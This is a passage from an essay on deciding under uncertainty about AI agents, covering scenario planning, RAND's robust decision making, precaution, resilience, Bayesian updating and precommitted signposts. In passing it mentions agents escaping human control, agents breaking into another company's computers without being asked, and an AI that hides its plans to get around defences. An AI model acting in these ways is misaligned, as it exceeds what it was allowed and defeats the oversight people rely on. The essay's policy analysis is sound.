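O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and courses, has applied the method to AI. It imagines one future in which AI soon does most office work and another in which AI spreads slowly, like earlier technologies, and looks for strategies that would succeed in both. For example, it advises firms not to build products that are profitable only while investors subsidise the price of AI. A firm that follows this advice can survive a crash in AI investment and benefit if the boom continues. But neither future includes agents that escape human control, so a strategy that works in both could still fail badly if agents did escape.

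### Robust decision making at RAND

Two stories can't cover every combination of circumstances. RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making to test policies in hundreds or thousands of futures with a computer. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is better decisions, not better predictions. An analysis has five steps:

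1. The people involved in the decision set out their aims, the available policies, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run the model for each policy in many different futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which a policy fails.
4. They compare what each policy gains and loses under those conditions.
5. They look for a better policy, which often starts with modest steps and changes if a signpost appears.

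They repeat the cycle until the decision-makers settle on a robust choice, according to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*.

An early study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs, and a computer search produced 1,611 varied futures. All were consistent with economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone worked best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise the combination did better, and it was only slightly worse in the futures where the tax alone worked best. The researchers then searched by computer for futures that would contradict their conclusion and found none.

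The researchers brought in probabilities only at the end, without first estimating the chance of severe climate damage. They found the 8% and 60% thresholds by working out how high that chance would have to be for the combination to beat the tax alone.

We can also use the third step to look for weak points in the government's preparations. If L is the loss that remains in the bad future after preparing, preparation beats doing nothing only when

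p > 5 / (105 − L).

This threshold is 8% when L is 40, 11% when L is 60, 20% when L is 80, and 50% when L is 95. The government could therefore learn a lot from a cheap test of its preparations, such as asking a hospital to work for a day without its agents.

Which policy is most robust depends on how "robust" is defined. Under one definition, it is the policy that does best in the most futures. That is doing nothing, which does best in two of the three. Under another, it is the policy that keeps regret below some limit in the most futures. If the limit is 30, preparation meets it in all three futures, doing nothing in two and a halt in one.

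Robust decision making also depends on the quality of its model. The climate researchers could check their model against fifty years of data on energy and growth, but there is no comparable record for agents that can replace workers. Running thousands of futures through a poor model would mainly reproduce its errors.

### Do these methods improve decisions?

Companies that use scenario planning tend to grow faster and earn more, but this may be because successful companies can afford planners. Experiments are more informative, but Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier ones, all with students. Scenarios made students less confident in their forecasts in one experiment and more confident in another. In the third, by Meissner and Wulf (2013), scenario planning made 252 graduate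 students less sensitive to how a choice was framed. Their decisions also improved, though the students rated these themselves.

Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops for transport experts who were advising American agencies on real investments in roads, railways and ports. The experts judged the investments before and after discussing three or four scenarios. In one workshop, their average confidence barely changed, moving from 81.1% to 81.4%. In another, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and keeping the money more flexible, and the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effect.

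The experts each studied a single scenario first, and their opinions tended to move towards whatever suited it. When they changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, and 69% were against it if it was wasteful. Someone who has just read *AI 2027* should expect a similar shift in their own opinions, and would do well to read a scenario with different assumptions before making plans.

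*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared people who saw scenarios with people who saw forecasts. Those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much attention the worst cases deserve.

Organisations can also ignore good scenarios. According to Wack, at most a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on its 1972 scenarios. Senior managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and Wilkinson and Kupers report that the company nearly ended the programme at least three times. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where leaders in 2006 rejected scenarios involving commercial human spaceflight. Many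 of them thought it unrealistic, though the discussions later contributed to partnerships with industry. The same article describes a study of 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated climate scenarios as a formality.

Most people who describe these methods have also practised them. Their evidence shows that scenarios can change what people choose, but there is much less evidence that the new choices turn out better. Lempert himself says robust decision making needs far more evaluation.

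### Small chances of extreme harm

The precautionary principle gives worst cases a lot of weight. In the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The case for applying the principle to AI agents is that proof of danger could come too late, because people can't stop an agent that has already shown it can defeat every attempt to stop it. A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a mistaken release, because developers can resume paused work.

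The objection is that people could then justify spending resources on any sufficiently vivid story. Suppose somebody describes a future 10,000 times as bad as the one in the original table, so that doing nothing leads to a loss of 1,000,000 and preparation still leaves a loss of 400,000. Preparation is now better than doing nothing if the chance of that future is above about 1 in 120,000. If a halt still limits the loss to 10, it becomes the best policy above about 1 in 9,000. Nobody can tell whether the chance is above or below these figures, and a writer can always make the imagined loss ten times larger.

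Extreme scenarios can also support opposite decisions. A halt might prevent agents from taking over the world, but it might also prevent them from finding a vaccine against a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk.

One way to limit the influence of such stories without ignoring them is to ask for evidence of at least some of their steps. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, showed that agents can break into another company's computers without being asked, although it didn't show that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down. Anyone who demands such evidence for a story of disaster should demand the same for the story of the missing vaccine.

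A government can also cap its spending on unlikely disasters. If it sets aside 2% of its research budget for them, any money for a newly proposed disaster has to come from that 2% and not from hospitals. The cap shouldn't be permanent, because good evidence may show that a disaster is likely enough to belong in the main budget. Within the cap, the government can start with research that would show whether the danger is real, and with measures that are useful anyway. Better security for hospital computers would protect them from criminals even if AI agents never attacked.

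The case for a precaution is fairly good when it is easy to carry out and reverse. A full halt needs much better evidence, because it would do great harm if the predicted scenario turned out to be wrong.

### Resilience, and harms that allow no recovery

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to depend as little as possible on such probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. Their proposals include stronger cybersecurity, better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

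They also oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because society would then depend on those companies' safeguards and one failure could affect everybody. They think many defences work better outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check for other signs of fraud.

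Resilience helps even when people have imagined the wrong danger. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers is better prepared for a criminal's attack, an agent's mistake or a power cut.

The main objection to relying on resilience is that some harms allow no recovery. Resilience requires people to survive the first failure and learn from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive a first failure with superintelligence. Less extreme harms can be irreversible without being fatal. In the grim ending of CFG's Plateau scenario, published in full in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), criminals download a model that nobody can then recall, but society eventually adapts to their attacks.

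Defenders of resilience can reply that even extreme harms usually require several steps, some of which people can block. A terrorist who gets the design of a virus from an agent still has to obtain the DNA, and the companies that make DNA can screen the orders they receive. This is a good reply when the danger is a person with a powerful tool, but it is less convincing for an AI that hides its plans and looks for ways around each defence.

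This dispute is about the 40 in the loss table, which is the loss if the bad future arrives after people have prepared for it. If people can contain and repair most of the damage, 40 may be about right. If the bad future allows no recovery, the loss could be close to 100, and the preparation would have achieved almost nothing. Resilience is therefore a sensible general policy, but it needs to include some prevention aimed at the few harms that nobody could repair. Such prevention doesn't necessarily require halting AI. A government could forbid agents to order DNA or control nuclear weapons while still allowing them to do payroll.

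### How far an observation should move a credence

Whatever a reader decides to do, her credences should change as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If S is a scenario and E is an observation, then

P(S given E) = P(S) × P(E given S) / [P(S) × P(E given S) + P(not S) × P(E given not S)].

Take a reader with a 30% credence that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear by May 2030. She chooses a signpost: whether next year's figures show almost no fall in the number of those jobs. She thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing almost no fall if the scenario is true, since most of the losses could come later, and a 90% chance if it is false. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the figures do show almost no fall, her credence becomes

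(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81 ≈ 22%.

The calculation is easier with odds. She starts with odds of 3 to 7 and multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, which gives 2 to 7. The two thirds measures the strength of the evidence, and the further it is from 1, the more she should revise her odds.

If the figures show a substantial fall, the probabilities are 40% and 10%, and her credence rises to about 63%. She had thought this result much less likely than the other, so it moves her credence further. Before the figures come out, she expects an 81% chance of ending at 22% and a 19% chance of ending at 63%, which average to the 30% she started with. If she finds that both results would make her more confident in the scenario, she has made a mistake.

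Weak evidence should barely change her credence. Suppose an agent sets a new record on a software test, which she thought 95% likely if the scenario was true and 90% likely if it was false. Her credence should rise only from 30% to 31%. Ten independent observations of that strength would raise it to about 42%, but ten articles about the same record count as only one observation.

A change in credence doesn't always call for a change of plan. If the government's credence in the bad future falls from 30% to 22%, it should keep preparing, because both figures lie between 8% and 60%.

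### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

People often reinterpret a signpost once they know the outcome. A sceptic who said agents would never finish a week's work may decide, after they finish a week of software work, that software doesn't count. An enthusiast whose predicted date has passed may say she always meant a later one. So it helps to write down beforehand what to observe, who will measure it, by when, and what to do in response.

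The carbon study in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* included rules of this kind. The government would end a subsidy once the new technology reached a certain market share, or if it had not reached a lower share after a set number of years. But the researchers did not examine how one legislature could make later ones follow the rules.

For example, in August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising its 0.5% interest rate until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%, unless inflation or financial stability became a concern. It expected unemployment to take about three years to fall that far. By January 2014 unemployment was already down to 7.1%, although the economy was still weak. The following month the Bank replaced the single figure with a broader assessment of the economy, and it did not raise the rate for more than three years.

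The Bank had promised only to reconsider at 7%, so it didn't break its word, and raising the rate might well have done harm. But outsiders found it hard to tell whether the Bank was learning from events or changing its criteria to avoid acting on them. It could have made this clearer by saying in 2013 what it would do if unemployment fell quickly while the economy stayed weak. Commitments are even harder to keep when keeping them helps a competitor, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

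A commitment is therefore more likely to last if it is not too burdensome to keep and someone else can check it. The table gives examples with illustrative figures.

| Who | What they do now | Signpost | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm whose agents run payroll | A clerk approves every payment above $1,000 | For a year, an outside auditor sends forged invoices and the agents pay none of them | Raise the limit to $10,000 |
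| The thirty-year-old with a pension | She keeps saving | The government has paid every adult an income she could retire on for five years | Save less |
| A government | It drafts a law on income support | Official figures show office employment down 10% in a year while output holds steady | Start the payments |

Each of these steps is fairly easy to reverse. If the payroll agents start making mistakes, the firm can lower the limit again the same day. A signpost that triggers a full halt should be much harder to set off by accident, because a false alarm would cost 40 or 60 instead of 5.
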